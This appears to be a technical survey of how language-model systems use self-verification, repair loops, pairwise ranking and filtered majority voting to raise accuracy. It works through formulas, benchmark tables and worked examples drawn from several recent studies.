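With 100 attempts, it is 87%.

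On most questions the model will sometimes be right. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt is correct, $A$ the chance that a correct attempt passes all the checks, and $B$ the chance that a wrong one does. If attempts are independent and the loop continues until one passes, the accepted response is correct with probability

$$\frac{pA}{pA + (1-p)B}.$$

With $A = 59\%$ and $B = 2\%$, this is 97% when half of all attempts are correct, 77% when a tenth are, and 23% when one in a hundred is. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. With more attempts, more questions get an answer, but the extra answers come mostly from questions where $p$ is low, so they are the least reliable. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) argued similarly that resampling with an imperfect verifier can't separate the wrong solutions that pass from the correct ones, even with a larger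 compute budget.

Rejecting correct responses makes such a loop less reliable as well as slower, though Han treats it as only making the loop slower. According to the formula, a lower $A$ makes the accepted response less likely to be correct, because each time the loop rejects a correct response, a wrong one may pass before the next correct one appears.

Each repair depends on the attempt before it, which could help or hurt. A good bug report may lead the model to a correct proof, or it may lead the model to reword the faulty step until it passes the check.

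*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best test of this in practice. The researchers ran Huang and Yang's published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on IMO-ProofBench, their own set of 60 problems, and human experts marked the proofs. Each run went through at most 30 iterations of checking and repair. It returned a solution after five passed checks and exited without one after ten consecutive failed checks. The researchers allowed up to 100 parallel runs per problem and needed only one to return a solution. The points in the table are calculated from the percentages they report.

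| Problems | Points available | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic set (30 problems) | 210 | 116 (55.2%) | 146 (69.5%) |
| Advanced set (30 problems) | 210 | 37 (17.6%) | 52 (24.8%) |
| – new problems (18) | 126 | 20 (15.9%) | 22 (17.5%) |
| – altered IMO 2024 problems (6) | 42 | 3 (7.1%) | 8 (19.1%) |
| – USA olympiad 2025 (6) | 42 | 14 (33.3%) | 22 (52.4%) |

The pipeline improved every score, but it added only two points on the 18 new problems. Luong and colleagues suggest that large gaps between scores on new and published problems may reflect overfitting.

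The pipeline accepted proofs for 28 of the 30 advanced problems and returned nothing for the other two. The 28 proofs earned 52 points in total, so at most eight can have scored six or more out of seven. At least 20 therefore had serious faults, although each had passed five checks in a row.

The totals can't show how much of this came from errors the model never detects and how much from the number of attempts. Either could be enough to explain it. If 100 runs make ten attempts each, the chance that at least one wrong attempt passes among the 1,000 is 91%, even at the 0.24% rate that assumes independence.

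Other results suggest that the pipeline's success at the 2025 olympiad is hard to match on a limited budget. Huang, Tang and colleagues gave the same six problems to the newer Gemini 3 Pro and marked its proofs by hand, using the problem set's grading scheme. Its direct answers earned 13 of 42 points. With a similar repair loop that required 12 checks to agree, it earned 17 points and used about ten times as many tokens as it did when answering directly. With staged checks of the whole proof and its parts, it earned 22 points and used about eight times as many.

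### Ranking programs by their verdicts

A system can also use the number of positive verdicts as a score. In April 2026, Zhang, Guo and colleagues at ByteDance's AI research group, Seed, published a competitive programming system that does this. It uses a single model, Seed-OSS-36B, which they trained further to write and judge programs.

The full system runs 16 branches of up to 16 rounds each. In each round, the model writes or revises a program and then judges it in eight separate calls. If all eight verdicts are positive, the branch stops. Otherwise, the system picks a negative verdict at random and gives the model the program and that verdict's reasoning for the next revision. Every round ends with a check, so unlike SETS, the system never returns a program that the model hasn't judged.

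When all the branches have finished, the system returns the program with the most positive verdicts, even if the model later revised it. A program with seven of the eight can win if none has all eight. If programs tie, the system chooses the one from the earliest round, because a mistaken verdict can lead the model to break a correct program, and it settles any remaining ties at random. Each branch stops at its first unanimous verdict, so it can produce at most one program with eight. If several branches produce one, the program that took the fewest rounds wins. This may also reduce the risk of retrying, since a program that passes in the first round does not follow a long series of failures.

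Zhang, Guo and colleagues tested the system on 456 hard problems from AetherCode, a benchmark of contest problems in which hidden tests determine whether a program is correct. All figures are approximate.

| Set-up | Tokens per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One program, no checks | 60,000 | 34% |
| Several branches, no revisions | 160,000 | 45% |
| One branch with revisions | 160,000 | 49% |
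| One branch, up to 16 rounds | 500,000 | 55% |
| 16 branches, up to 16 rounds | 7.6 million | 61% |

GPT-5 with high reasoning effort solved about 46% of the problems. Revising one program used tokens more efficiently than writing several, but accuracy stopped improving at about 55%. Adding branches raised it another six points, to 61%, at about 15 times the cost. This matches the oracle accuracy of 16 single programs from the underlying model.

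### Why extra verdicts soon stop helping

In a separate test of an earlier version, without revisions, the model wrote eight programs per problem. Choosing among them with one verdict per program solved about 43% of problems, and choosing with eight verdicts per program solved about 48%. Picking a correct program whenever there was one would have solved 54%, so the extra verdicts closed a little less than half of the gap between one verdict and perfect selection. Zhang, Guo and colleagues conclude that the main limit is the model's ability to tell correct programs from wrong ones.

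Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested the checks in SETS. They asked models to check each response many times and scored the response by the share of verdicts that accepted it. They then measured the probability that a random correct response scores higher than a random wrong one. This probability rose with more verdicts but soon levelled off. They use this result to justify running many branches in SETS, since branches that begin with the same answer together check it several times.

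The levelling off occurs because a single verdict is partly a matter of chance. Averaging several verdicts removes that chance but leaves the model's underlying tendency to accept the response. If a model accepts a certain wrong proof 95% of the time and a certain correct one 80% of the time, more verdicts only make it more certain that the wrong proof will rank higher. *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) likewise points out that extra calls add expense but no evidence if one failure affects every check.

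### Comparing responses in pairs

A system can ask the model which of two responses is better instead of asking the same question again. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, argue that scoring responses one at a time leads to what they call calibration collapse. The model has nothing to compare a single response with, so an 8 out of 10 in one call may not mean the same as an 8 in another. Plausible but wrong responses often score too high.

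In one programming problem, 4 of 16 solutions were correct, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave a score of 10 out of 10 to 12 of the 16. At least eight wrong solutions therefore got full marks, and the chosen solution was too slow for large inputs. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) also reports frequent ties, which it attributes to systems keeping only the most probable score and discarding the probabilities the model gave to the others.

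The method in V1 shows the model two of its own responses and asks for a rating from 1 to 10 for each. Each comparison of responses $i$ and $j$ has a weight, $w_{ij}$. This is the gap between the two ratings divided by 9, the largest possible gap, or a small fixed minimum if the ratings are equal or nearly so. A clear win therefore counts for more than a narrow one. The overall score of response $i$ is its weighted share of wins,

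$$\mu_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij} v_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}},$$

where $v_{ij}$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs, but the method uses at most 48 comparisons. It first compares every response a minimum number of times. It then pairs responses with similar scores, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament, because those comparisons reveal the most about the ranking. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B reached 76.3% with this method and 72.5% with random pairs.

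Pairwise comparison also beat individual scores on the same 1–10 scale:

| Benchmark | Model | Scored one at a time | Compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming contests) | GPT-OSS-20B | 66.1% | 73.3% |
| CodeContests | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 39.4% | 46.1% |
| SWE-bench Lite (real software bugs) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.3% | 33.3% |

On HMMT, a maths competition, GPT-OSS-20B gained 10.0 percentage points and Qwen gained 6.7. On SWE-bench Lite, taking the first of the eight proposed fixes solved 26.3% of cases, so individual scoring added only two percentage points.

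Some of this advantage could come from using more calls, since the tournament may make three comparisons for every response. Singh and colleagues therefore also compared the methods using 64 calls each, including the calls that wrote the solutions. Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on the programming benchmarks when it compared solutions in pairs and 33% when it scored them individually. Matching the number of calls still favours pairwise comparison somewhat, because each comparison prompt contains two solutions.

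A tournament always produces a winner, even if all 16 responses are wrong. It can help choose which response to return, but deciding whether a branch should stop or make another correction still requires judging whether its response is correct.

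## Correcting rejected answers over several rounds

Whether several rounds of correction help depends on how often a correction fixes a wrong answer, how often it makes a right one wrong, and which answers the checker rejects.

### Revising in every round

In the simplest case there are no verdicts, and the model revises every answer in every round. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, describe this case with two probabilities. The confidence level, $CL$, is the chance that a right answer is still right after a revision. The critique score, $CS$, is the chance that a revision turns a wrong answer into a right one. An answer can be right after round $t$ because it was right before and stayed right, or because it was wrong and the model fixed it, so accuracy follows the recursion

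$$\mathrm{Acc}_t = CL \cdot \mathrm{Acc}_{t-1} + CS \cdot (1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{t-1}).$$

Accuracy stops changing when it reaches a value $U$ that the recursion leaves as it is. Putting $U$ on both sides and solving gives

$$U = \frac{CS}{1 - CL + CS}.$$

Subtracting $U$ from both sides of the recursion shows that each round multiplies the distance from $U$ by $\alpha = CL - CS$. After $t$ rounds,

$$\mathrm{Acc}_t = U - \alpha^t\,(U - \mathrm{Acc}_0).$$

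If $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, accuracy tends to $U$ whatever the starting point, and a smaller $\alpha$ gets it there faster. Suppose that $CL$ is 90% and $CS$ is 30%. Then $U$ is $0.3/0.4 = 75\%$ and $\alpha$ is 0.6:

| Rounds | Starting at 40% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0% | 84.0% |
| 2 | 62.4% | 80.4% |
| 3 | 67.4% | 78.2% |
| 5 | 72.3% | 76.2% |
| No limit | 75.0% | 75.0% |

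Accuracy rises in one column and falls in the other, although the model and prompt are the same. When accuracy starts at 90%, the first round corrects 3 of the 10 wrong answers in every 100 but makes 9 of the 90 right ones wrong. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell in the 2023 tests by Huang, Chen and colleagues, which would fit a limit of about 85%, but two rounds on 200 questions are too few to test the formula.

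Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, and eight datasets covering maths, code and general questions, though they did not run every model on every dataset. They estimated $CL$ and $CS$ from a single revision and used them to predict the whole curve, which closely matched the results of five actual rounds. They also set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy artificially to values from 0% to 100%, and its accuracy converged to the same level each time. Their prompt just asked the question again. When they added "Are you sure?", the model abandoned more of its right answers, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell towards a limit below its starting point.

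The derivation assumes that the model sees only its latest answer and that the two rates stay the same from round to round. SETS doesn't meet the first assumption, because it shows the model every earlier attempt in the branch. Yang and colleagues found that the rates were nearly constant for Llama3-8B, but they need not be when questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model starts with every answer wrong and never changes a right answer to a wrong one. On half of the questions it fixes 60% of its wrong answers in each round, and on the other half it fixes none. The first round gives a $CS$ of 30%, from which the formula predicts 51% accuracy after two rounds and 100% eventually. The true figures are 42% and 50%, because the questions the model can't fix make up a growing share of the wrong answers that remain. For the same reason, Yang and colleagues' result that accuracy reaches 100% with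 a perfect checker holds only if the model has some chance of fixing every question.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Consistency*, use the same recursion and state when revision helps. If $b = 1 - CL$ is the chance of breaking a right answer, accuracy rises above its starting value exactly when

$$CS\,(1 - \mathrm{Acc}_0) > b\,\mathrm{Acc}_0.$$

They wrote a prompt meant to keep $b$ low. It includes the model's full previous solution, labels it only "a previous attempt", and asks for an independent solution. The model repeats this several times and returns its last answer. Averaged over five maths competition sets, accuracy rose from 34.8% to 39.7% for Qwen3-1.7B, from 55.8% to 64.3% for Qwen3-4B, and from 60.1% to 66.3% for Qwen3-8B. The models corrected more answers than they made wrong, even though they revised every answer without being told that anything was wrong.

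### Stopping when the model accepts

In SETS, a branch ends as soon as the language model accepts a response, so the recursion must change. The mathematical model below uses assumed rates for illustration and is not a published result.

Suppose that 40% of first answers are right. The checker accepts a right answer 90% of the time and a wrong one with probability $f$, the false acceptance rate. Correction fixes 30% of the rejected wrong answers and keeps 80% of the rejected right answers right. The branch has no limit on rounds.

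Let $R$ be the chance that a branch ends with a right answer if its current answer is right, and $W$ the same chance if its current answer is wrong. Then

$$R = 0.9 + 0.1\,(0.8R + 0.2W),$$

$$W = (1-f)\,(0.3R + 0.7W).$$

In the first equation, the branch either stops with a right answer or goes through a correction that may make that answer wrong. In the second, the branch can end with a right answer only if the checker rejects the wrong one, so the whole right-hand side is multiplied by $1-f$.

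With $f = 40\%$, the second equation gives $W = 0.31R$. Substituting this into the first gives $R = 98.5\%$ and $W = 30.6\%$. Since 40% of branches start right and 60% start wrong, final accuracy is

$$0.4 \times 98.5\% + 0.6 \times 30.6\% \approx 58\%.$$

With $f = 80\%$, $R$ is 98.0%, $W$ is only 6.8%, and final accuracy is about 43%, three points above that of the first answers. Running the loop longer does not increase this gain.

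Most of the final errors are wrong answers that the checker accepts at the first check. Of 100 first answers, 60 are wrong, and the checker accepts 24 of them if $f$ is 40% or 48 if it is 80%. Those answers are never corrected, so better corrections help much less when $f$ is high. If corrections fixed 60% of wrong answers instead of 30%, final accuracy would rise by ten points, to 68%, with $f$ at 40%, but by only four, to 47%, with $f$ at 80%. Lowering $f$ from 40% to 20% while corrections still fix 30% would raise final accuracy to 72%.

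A branch that starts from a wrong answer has at most an even chance of ending with a right one if the checker accepts wrong answers at least as often as corrections fix them. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) similarly finds that Huang and Yang's pipeline, which needs five passes, has at most an even chance of ending with a correct solution when the problem is hard and the checking is overconfident.

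Suppose instead that the loop rechecked every answer in each round, including accepted ones, with the same rates. A right answer would then stay right through a round 98% of the time, and a wrong one would become right 18% of the time with $f$ at 40%. By the recursion, accuracy would tend to $0.18/0.20 = 90\%$, or to 75% with $f$ at 80%. These figures assume that each new verdict is independent of the last, which is far from true for verdicts on the same answer. They still show that stopping on acceptance can lower accuracy considerably.

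### How often models find and fix their errors

Chen and colleagues measured detection and correction separately for four models on six tasks. They treated errors as the positive class, so recall is the share of wrong answers that the model rejected, and precision is the share of its rejections that were correct. Subtracting recall from 100% gives the false acceptance rate. The table shows ten of the 24 model-task combinations, with changes in percentage points.

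| Task and model | Initial accuracy | Recall | Precision | Change after one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 89.2% | +18.8 | +22.2 |
| Meeting Planning, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50.5% | 83.2% | 79.7% | +10.8 | +14.9 |
| Trip Planning, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.4% | 94.0% | 97.5% | +6.9 | +10.9 |
| Logic puzzles, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.7% | 40.0% | 72.2% | +1.3 | 0.0 |
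| MATH-500, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.2% | 61.8% | 68.1% | +2.6 | +4.0 |
| MATH-500, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 93.2% | 74.6% | 55.3% | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| MATH-500, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.8% | 56.1% | 14.9% | −3.8 | −1.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.3% | 45.7% | 16.3% | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| AIME, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 23.3% | 71.7% | 89.2% | −5.0 | −1.7 |
| AIME, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.0% | 35.3% | 94.7% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

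After two rounds, accuracy was higher in 19 of the 24 combinations, unchanged in three and lower in two. The detection and correction tests seem to have used different samples of answers, so the columns can't be combined into exact counts.

The largest gain, by Gemini 1.5 Pro on LiveCodeBench, and the loss by Gemini 2.5 Flash on MATH-500 differ partly because Gemini 1.5 Pro had many more wrong answers to correct. Its percentages fit a sample with 205 wrong answers and 237 right ones, in which it rejected 140 of the wrong answers and 17 of the right ones. About nine in ten corrections therefore started from a real error. The percentages for Gemini 2.5 Flash fit a sample with 41 wrong answers and 459 right ones, in which it rejected 23 of the wrong answers and 131 of the right ones, so about six in seven corrections started from an answer that was already right.

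Much of this is a base-rate effect. When most answers are right, even a checker that rejects a small share of them makes more mistaken rejections than justified ones. A checker with the error rates from LiveCodeBench would have rejected 28 wrong and 33 right answers in the MATH-500 sample. The rest of the difference comes from the checker. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 29% of its right answers on MATH-500, compared with 7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on LiveCodeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which also started above 90% on MATH-500, rejected only about 9% of its right answers and gained slightly.

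How many mistaken rejections a loop can tolerate depends on the corrections. If a correction fixes a wrong answer with probability $c$ and breaks a right one with probability $d$, a round of corrections helps when precision is above

$$\frac{d}{c+d}.$$

At the previous model's assumed rates, $c = 30\%$ and $d = 20\%$, precision has to exceed 40% for correction to raise accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash's precision on MATH-500 is far below that. At those rates it would fix about 7 answers and break about 26, a loss of 3.9 points. The measured loss was 3.8 points, though the match is partly luck because the rates are assumptions. On LiveCodeBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rejections were almost as unreliable, yet its accuracy rose by 0.9 points. Its corrections there must have left intact most of the right answers it had rejected.

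Base rates don't explain the AIME results. Nine in ten of Gemini 1.5 Pro's rejections on AIME were justified, yet its accuracy fell by five points after one round. That drop is only three of 60 problems, but to improve, the model would have had to solve problems it had just gotten wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy didn't improve either, although 95% of its rejections were justified.

Trip Planning shows a milder version of the same limit. Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected 94% of its wrong plans, but one round of correction produced a net gain of only about one correct plan for every eight wrong plans it rejected. On LiveCodeBench, the net gain was nearly six correct answers for every ten wrong answers rejected. One likely reason is that checking a program's predicted output usually means working out the real output, so the model already has the correct answer when it makes the correction. In trip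 planning, a model can find that a plan breaks a constraint without finding a plan that satisfies all of them.

### How many rounds to run

Chen and colleagues also varied the maximum number of rounds while keeping the total number of output tokens fixed, so more rounds meant fewer branches. More rounds generally raised accuracy, though the gain varied by task. On the two planning tasks, the gains diminished after four rounds. They recommend a limit of four rounds and a large number of branches, such as 50.

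The stop-on-acceptance model produces a similar pattern. The table gives its accuracy when a branch that reaches the limit keeps its last correction, as SETS does:

| Maximum rounds | False acceptance rate 40% | False acceptance rate 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 42.8% |
| 2 | 54.4% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 56.3% | 43.3% |
| 4 | 57.1% | 43.3% |
| No limit | 57.7% | 43.3% |

Each round has fewer answers to correct than the last because the model has already accepted most answers, rightly or wrongly. With the more lenient checker, nearly all the gain comes in the first round.

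In practice, later rounds may be worse than the model predicts, because it keeps its rates fixed. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, measured the checker's performance separately in each round. Self-correction fixed more answers than it broke overall, but the language models became steadily worse at recognising right answers still in the loop. Selection probably explains part of this, because right answers that are easy to recognise leave the loop early and the checker tends to reject those that remain.

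A fixed limit on rounds ignores how likely the current answer is to be right. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating this probability from several checks of the answer, and correcting the answer only if the estimate is below $c/(c+d)$, where $c$ is the chance that a correction fixes a wrong answer and $d$ is the chance that it spoils a right one. With $c = 30\%$ and $d = 20\%$, the threshold is 60%. Above that, a correction is more likely to do harm than good, even if the latest check rejected the answer. The checker's error rates affect the quality of the estimate but not the threshold. Applying the rule requires measuring $c$ and $d$ first, which takes up to 300 labelled pairs of answers from before and after a correction.

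In a stress test on GSM8K, the rule's final accuracy was 60.6 percentage points higher than that of a loop that always made five corrections, and it made only 0.72 corrections per question on average. The gain was so large because the corrections often made right answers wrong. The chance of this reached about 94% in some experiments, so most of the benefit probably came from leaving answers alone.

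### Agents that check their work by running it

The models in these tests mostly judged text. A terminal agent, a model that works by typing commands into a computer, can also run its program or inspect the files it has made. Luo, Wei and colleagues (*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, 2026) studied ten such agents on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, with three runs per task. They used language models to read the record of each run and find when the agent first had a complete solution. They then replayed the commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official tests to see whether the agent's own check had reached the right conclusion.

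The agents checked 99.5% of their first complete solutions, although the basic prompt did not tell them to. When they reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. But they caught only 61% of wrong solutions and repaired only 49% of the errors they found. The success rate still rose from 32% for first solutions to 57% at the end.

| Agent's model | First solution correct | Errors found | Found errors repaired | Final solution correct |
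|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 24% | 27% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 76% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 75% | 79% |
| Average of all ten | 32% | 61% | 49% | 57% |

The strongest agents were far better at repairing errors than the weakest one, but they found a smaller share of their own errors, perhaps because a strong model's remaining errors are subtler. Across the ten agents, the correlation between repair rate and final success was 0.98. That doesn't prove that better repair alone would raise success, since a model that is good at the tasks will also be good at repairing its solutions.

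Base rates affect the reliability of acceptances as well as rejections. The agents' checks passed 90% of correct solutions, but two thirds of first solutions were wrong, and the checks passed nearly four in ten of those too. As a result, only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct, so an agent that stopped at its first clean check would be wrong about half the time.

Luo and colleagues also tried to train the missing skills. A smaller model wrote a first solution, a stronger model checked and repaired it, and the smaller model then learned from that continuation. This raised the success rates of three Qwen3.5 models by 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points. It worked better than training on solutions written entirely by the stronger model, which contained no examples of repairing the smaller model's kind of mistake.

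### Revising an answer or starting again

Every correction uses computation that could have produced a new, independent response. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, divide the budget between the two without asking the model for a verdict. Their method works as follows:

1. Sample four responses.
2. Ask the model to return a corrected version of each one, or to copy it exactly if nothing needs correcting. This step uses greedy decoding, so the same input gives the same output.
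3. If the text has changed, revise it again.
4. If the text has not changed at all, further revision would only repeat it. Keep its answer as a vote and sample a new response in its place.
5. When the budget runs out, take a majority vote.

Copying takes little time because the system treats the old response as a draft and checks up to 32 of its tokens in one step, instead of generating them one by one.

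One MATH-500 problem asks what kind of curve $\left(\frac{x}{2}-3\right)^2 + y^2 = 10$ describes. The curve is an ellipse, but many responses identify it as a circle. One response from Qwen2.5-Math-7B started with "circle" and kept that answer through two revisions, although most of its text changed. The third revision kept a derivation showing that the curve is an ellipse and replaced the ending that contradicted it. The fourth changed nothing, so the method stopped revising and counted a vote for "ellipse", which won 13 votes to 5. A plain majority vote with the same budget returned "circle", 34 votes to 27.

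A response that has stopped changing can still be wrong. The researchers also tried stopping once the final answer stayed the same, even if the rest of the text was still changing. That rule would have kept "circle" in the example. But it scored 2.2 points higher than waiting for the whole text to settle on OlympiadBench, a set of hard competition problems, and was about as accurate on MATH-500, because stopping earlier left room for roughly twice as many new responses.

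New responses contributed more than revisions did. With the largest budget on MATH-500, the method reached 84.6%, but only 81.5% if it stopped once the first four responses had settled. The answer rarely changed after four revisions, in line with the limit that Chen and colleagues recommend. At equal computation, the full method matched plain majority voting on three of five maths benchmarks and trailed by up to 7.3 points on the other two. It was faster because it needed only 41% to 61% as many sequential steps.

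Bilal and colleagues also counted how many answers each way of revising fixed and broke on MATH-500:

| Method | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Replay Refinement | 663 | 357 |
| Self-Refine, four revisions in every case | 173 | 96 |
| Separate critique and correction, adapted from SETS | 244 | 258 |
| Repeated continuation with random sampling | 218 | 278 |

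The version adapted from SETS changed slightly more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. But it differs from SETS in two ways that may matter. It stops when the text stays the same, whereas SETS stops when the model accepts the answer, and its critique prompt tells the model not to solve the problem again. In the multiple-of-30 example, the model found its error by solving the problem again.

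Across models and benchmarks, the share of revisions that fixed an answer minus the share that broke one predicted whether the method would beat plain voting, with a correlation of 0.76. When this difference was above 0.25 percentage points, the method beat voting by 1.3 points on average, and when it was negative, the method trailed by 8.7 points. The largest gains were 7.0 and 14.5 points, in two tests with Google's Gemma 4. They came mainly from formatting, since only about 40% of first responses put the final answer in the required box and nearly all of the revised ones did.

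## How the vote over verified responses picks the final answer

After the sampling, the checks and any corrections, a program has to reduce the remaining responses to one answer. The simplest rule that uses the verdicts is the filtered vote. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, define it under the name Filter-Vote:

1. Sample $K$ responses to the question independently.
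2. Ask the model to check each response. Set $w_k = 1$ if it accepts response $k$ and $w_k = 0$ if it rejects it.
3. If the model has accepted at least one response, return the most frequent final answer among the accepted ones.
4. If it has rejected every response, return the most frequent final answer among all $K$.

With $a_k$ for the final answer of response $k$, step 3 returns

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\mathbb{1}(a_k = a).$$

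Step 4 guarantees an answer, which matters on questions where the checker rejects nearly every response. If the checker accepts 5% of the responses to a question, there is a 36% chance that it accepts none of 20, in which case a plain vote decides. There is also a 38% chance that it accepts exactly one, and that response's answer wins even if no other response agrees with it.

### Which answer wins

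Let $p_a$ be the share of samples that end in answer $a$, and $r_a$ the share of those that the checker accepts. Each new sample adds a vote for $a$ with probability $p_a r_a$. The gap between the tallies of two answers $a$ and $b$ therefore grows by $p_a r_a - p_b r_b$ per sample on average, while its random fluctuations grow only with the square root of the number of samples. With enough samples, the winner is the answer with the largest product

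$$p_a \times r_a,$$

its sampling frequency times its acceptance rate. A plain vote is the special case in which every answer has the same acceptance rate.

Suppose the right answer appears in 30% of samples and the checker accepts it 90% of the time, so 27% of all samples give the right answer and pass the check. The most popular wrong answer appears in 45% of samples. If the checker accepts it 50% of the time, 22.5% of all samples give that answer and pass, and the right answer wins. If the checker accepts it 70% of the time, that share rises to 31.5% and the wrong answer wins. The two answers tie when the checker accepts the wrong one $0.27/0.45 = 60\%$ of the time. When the wrong answer leads 45 to 30 before checking, the right answer wins only if its acceptance rate is more than 1.5 times the wrong answer's.

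The result is much less certain with a realistic number of samples. The table gives the approximate chance that the right answer beats this rival, assuming that ties are broken at random and the other 25% of samples are scattered over many answers.

| Samples | Plain vote | Filtered, rival accepted 50% of the time | Filtered, rival accepted 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22% | 61% | 40% |
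| 100 | 4% | 74% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 98% | 3% |

With 20 samples, even the more lenient checker nearly doubles the chance of a right answer. With 1,000, it merely delays a near-certain failure.

The overall false acceptance rate can't predict the outcome, because it averages over all wrong answers. A checker that accepts the popular wrong answer 70% of the time and every other wrong answer 5% of the time has a false acceptance rate of 47%, well below the 60% threshold, but the popular wrong answer still wins. A filter needs to catch the most common wrong answer, because catching many rare ones makes little difference to the vote.

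If the checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer, each answer's acceptance rate is either 0 or 1. The filter then removes some answers and leaves the order of the others unchanged. In the example, it either removes the popular wrong answer or lets it win by 45 to 30.

### Why more samples can lower accuracy

Suppose every question has two possible answers. The model is right 80% of the time on 90% of questions and 40% of the time on the other 10%, so a single response is right $0.9 \times 80\% + 0.1 \times 40\% = 76\%$ of the time. With more votes, accuracy approaches 100% on the easy questions and 0% on the hard ones. Overall accuracy therefore approaches 90%, but it first rises above 90% and then falls back.

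The reason becomes clear from adding two votes to an odd number, $K = 2M-1$. The two new votes can change the result only if one answer leads by a single vote and both go to the other. Let $p$ be the chance that a response is right. The right answer leads by one vote with probability $\binom{2M-1}{M}p^M(1-p)^{M-1}$ and then loses with probability $(1-p)^2$. It trails by one vote with probability $\binom{2M-1}{M}p^{M-1}(1-p)^M$ and then wins with probability $p^2$. Subtracting the losses from the gains shows how much the two votes add to accuracy:

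$$F(K+2) - F(K) = \binom{2M-1}{M}\,[p(1-p)]^M\,(2p-1).$$

The change is positive if $p$ is above one half and negative if it is below. In the example, $p(1-p)$ is 0.16 for easy questions and 0.24 for hard ones, so two more votes raise overall accuracy when

$$0.9 \times 0.16^M \times 0.6 \;>\; 0.1 \times 0.24^M \times 0.2,$$

which simplifies to $1.5^M < 27$. This holds up to $M = 8$, the step from 15 votes to 17. Every later step lowers accuracy.

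| Responses | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 94% | 32% | 88.0% |
| 17 | 99.7% | 20% | 91.8% |
| 51 | 100% | 7% | 90.7% |
| 101 | 100% | 2% | 90.2% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 90.0% |

The peak arises because 40% is closer to 50% than 80% is, so votes on the hard questions take more responses to settle. By 17 responses, accuracy on the easy questions has nearly stopped rising, but the model still gets a fifth of the hard ones right. If the hard questions settle faster, accuracy can fall first and then rise, as it did when Chen, Davis and colleagues simulated success rates of 65% and 10%. Their general theorem, as printed, gives the wrong conditions for these patterns, but the increment formula in its proof is correct.

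With a share $\alpha$ of easy questions, and success rates $p_1$ on easy questions and $p_2$ on hard ones, the best number of responses is roughly

$$K^* = \frac{2\ln\dfrac{\alpha(2p_1-1)}{(1-\alpha)(1-2p_2)}}{\ln\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}},$$

when accuracy rises and then falls. In the example, this gives 16.3. Across the 15 simulated mixtures that Chen, Davis and colleagues report, the best number ranged from 1 to 30. Applying the formula to real questions requires estimates of $p_1$ and $p_2$, and therefore some questions with known answers.

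The same patterns appeared with a real model. Chen, Davis and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each question from four multiple-choice benchmarks 400 times, then drew from those answers to simulate votes of different sizes. On AVERITEC, a set of 500 claims to check against evidence, the accuracy of both plain and filtered votes rose and then fell as the number of answers grew. On high-school physics questions, the plain vote's accuracy followed the same pattern, but the filtered vote's accuracy fell and then rose.

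A filter can change which questions are hard. In the two-answer example, the model gives the right answer to a hard question 40% of the time. If the checker accepts right answers 90% of the time and wrong ones 30% of the time, 67% of the accepted responses are right, so more samples make the vote more likely to pick the right answer. If it accepts wrong ones 70% of the time, only 46% of the accepted responses are right, and more samples still lead to the wrong answer, though more slowly than without the filter. A filter can also make an easy question hard if the checker rejects the right answer more often than the leading wrong one.

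The check prompt in this experiment included the instruction to "find problems with your answer", which is similar to one of the prompts in the 2023 self-correction tests. GPT-3.5 may therefore have rejected more correct answers than it would have with a neutral prompt.

### Voting on hard science questions

Voting can lower accuracy on most questions in a difficult benchmark, as it did for two models in the August 2026 study *When Self-Consistency Backfires*. The study collected at least 64 responses from Qwen2.5-7B and from Llama-3-8B to each question in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science benchmark, and compared the expected accuracy of a vote over 64 responses with that of a single response. Preregistered tests on 151 of the 198 questions confirmed the result, with voting lowering accuracy on 60% of them for Qwen and 66% for Llama.

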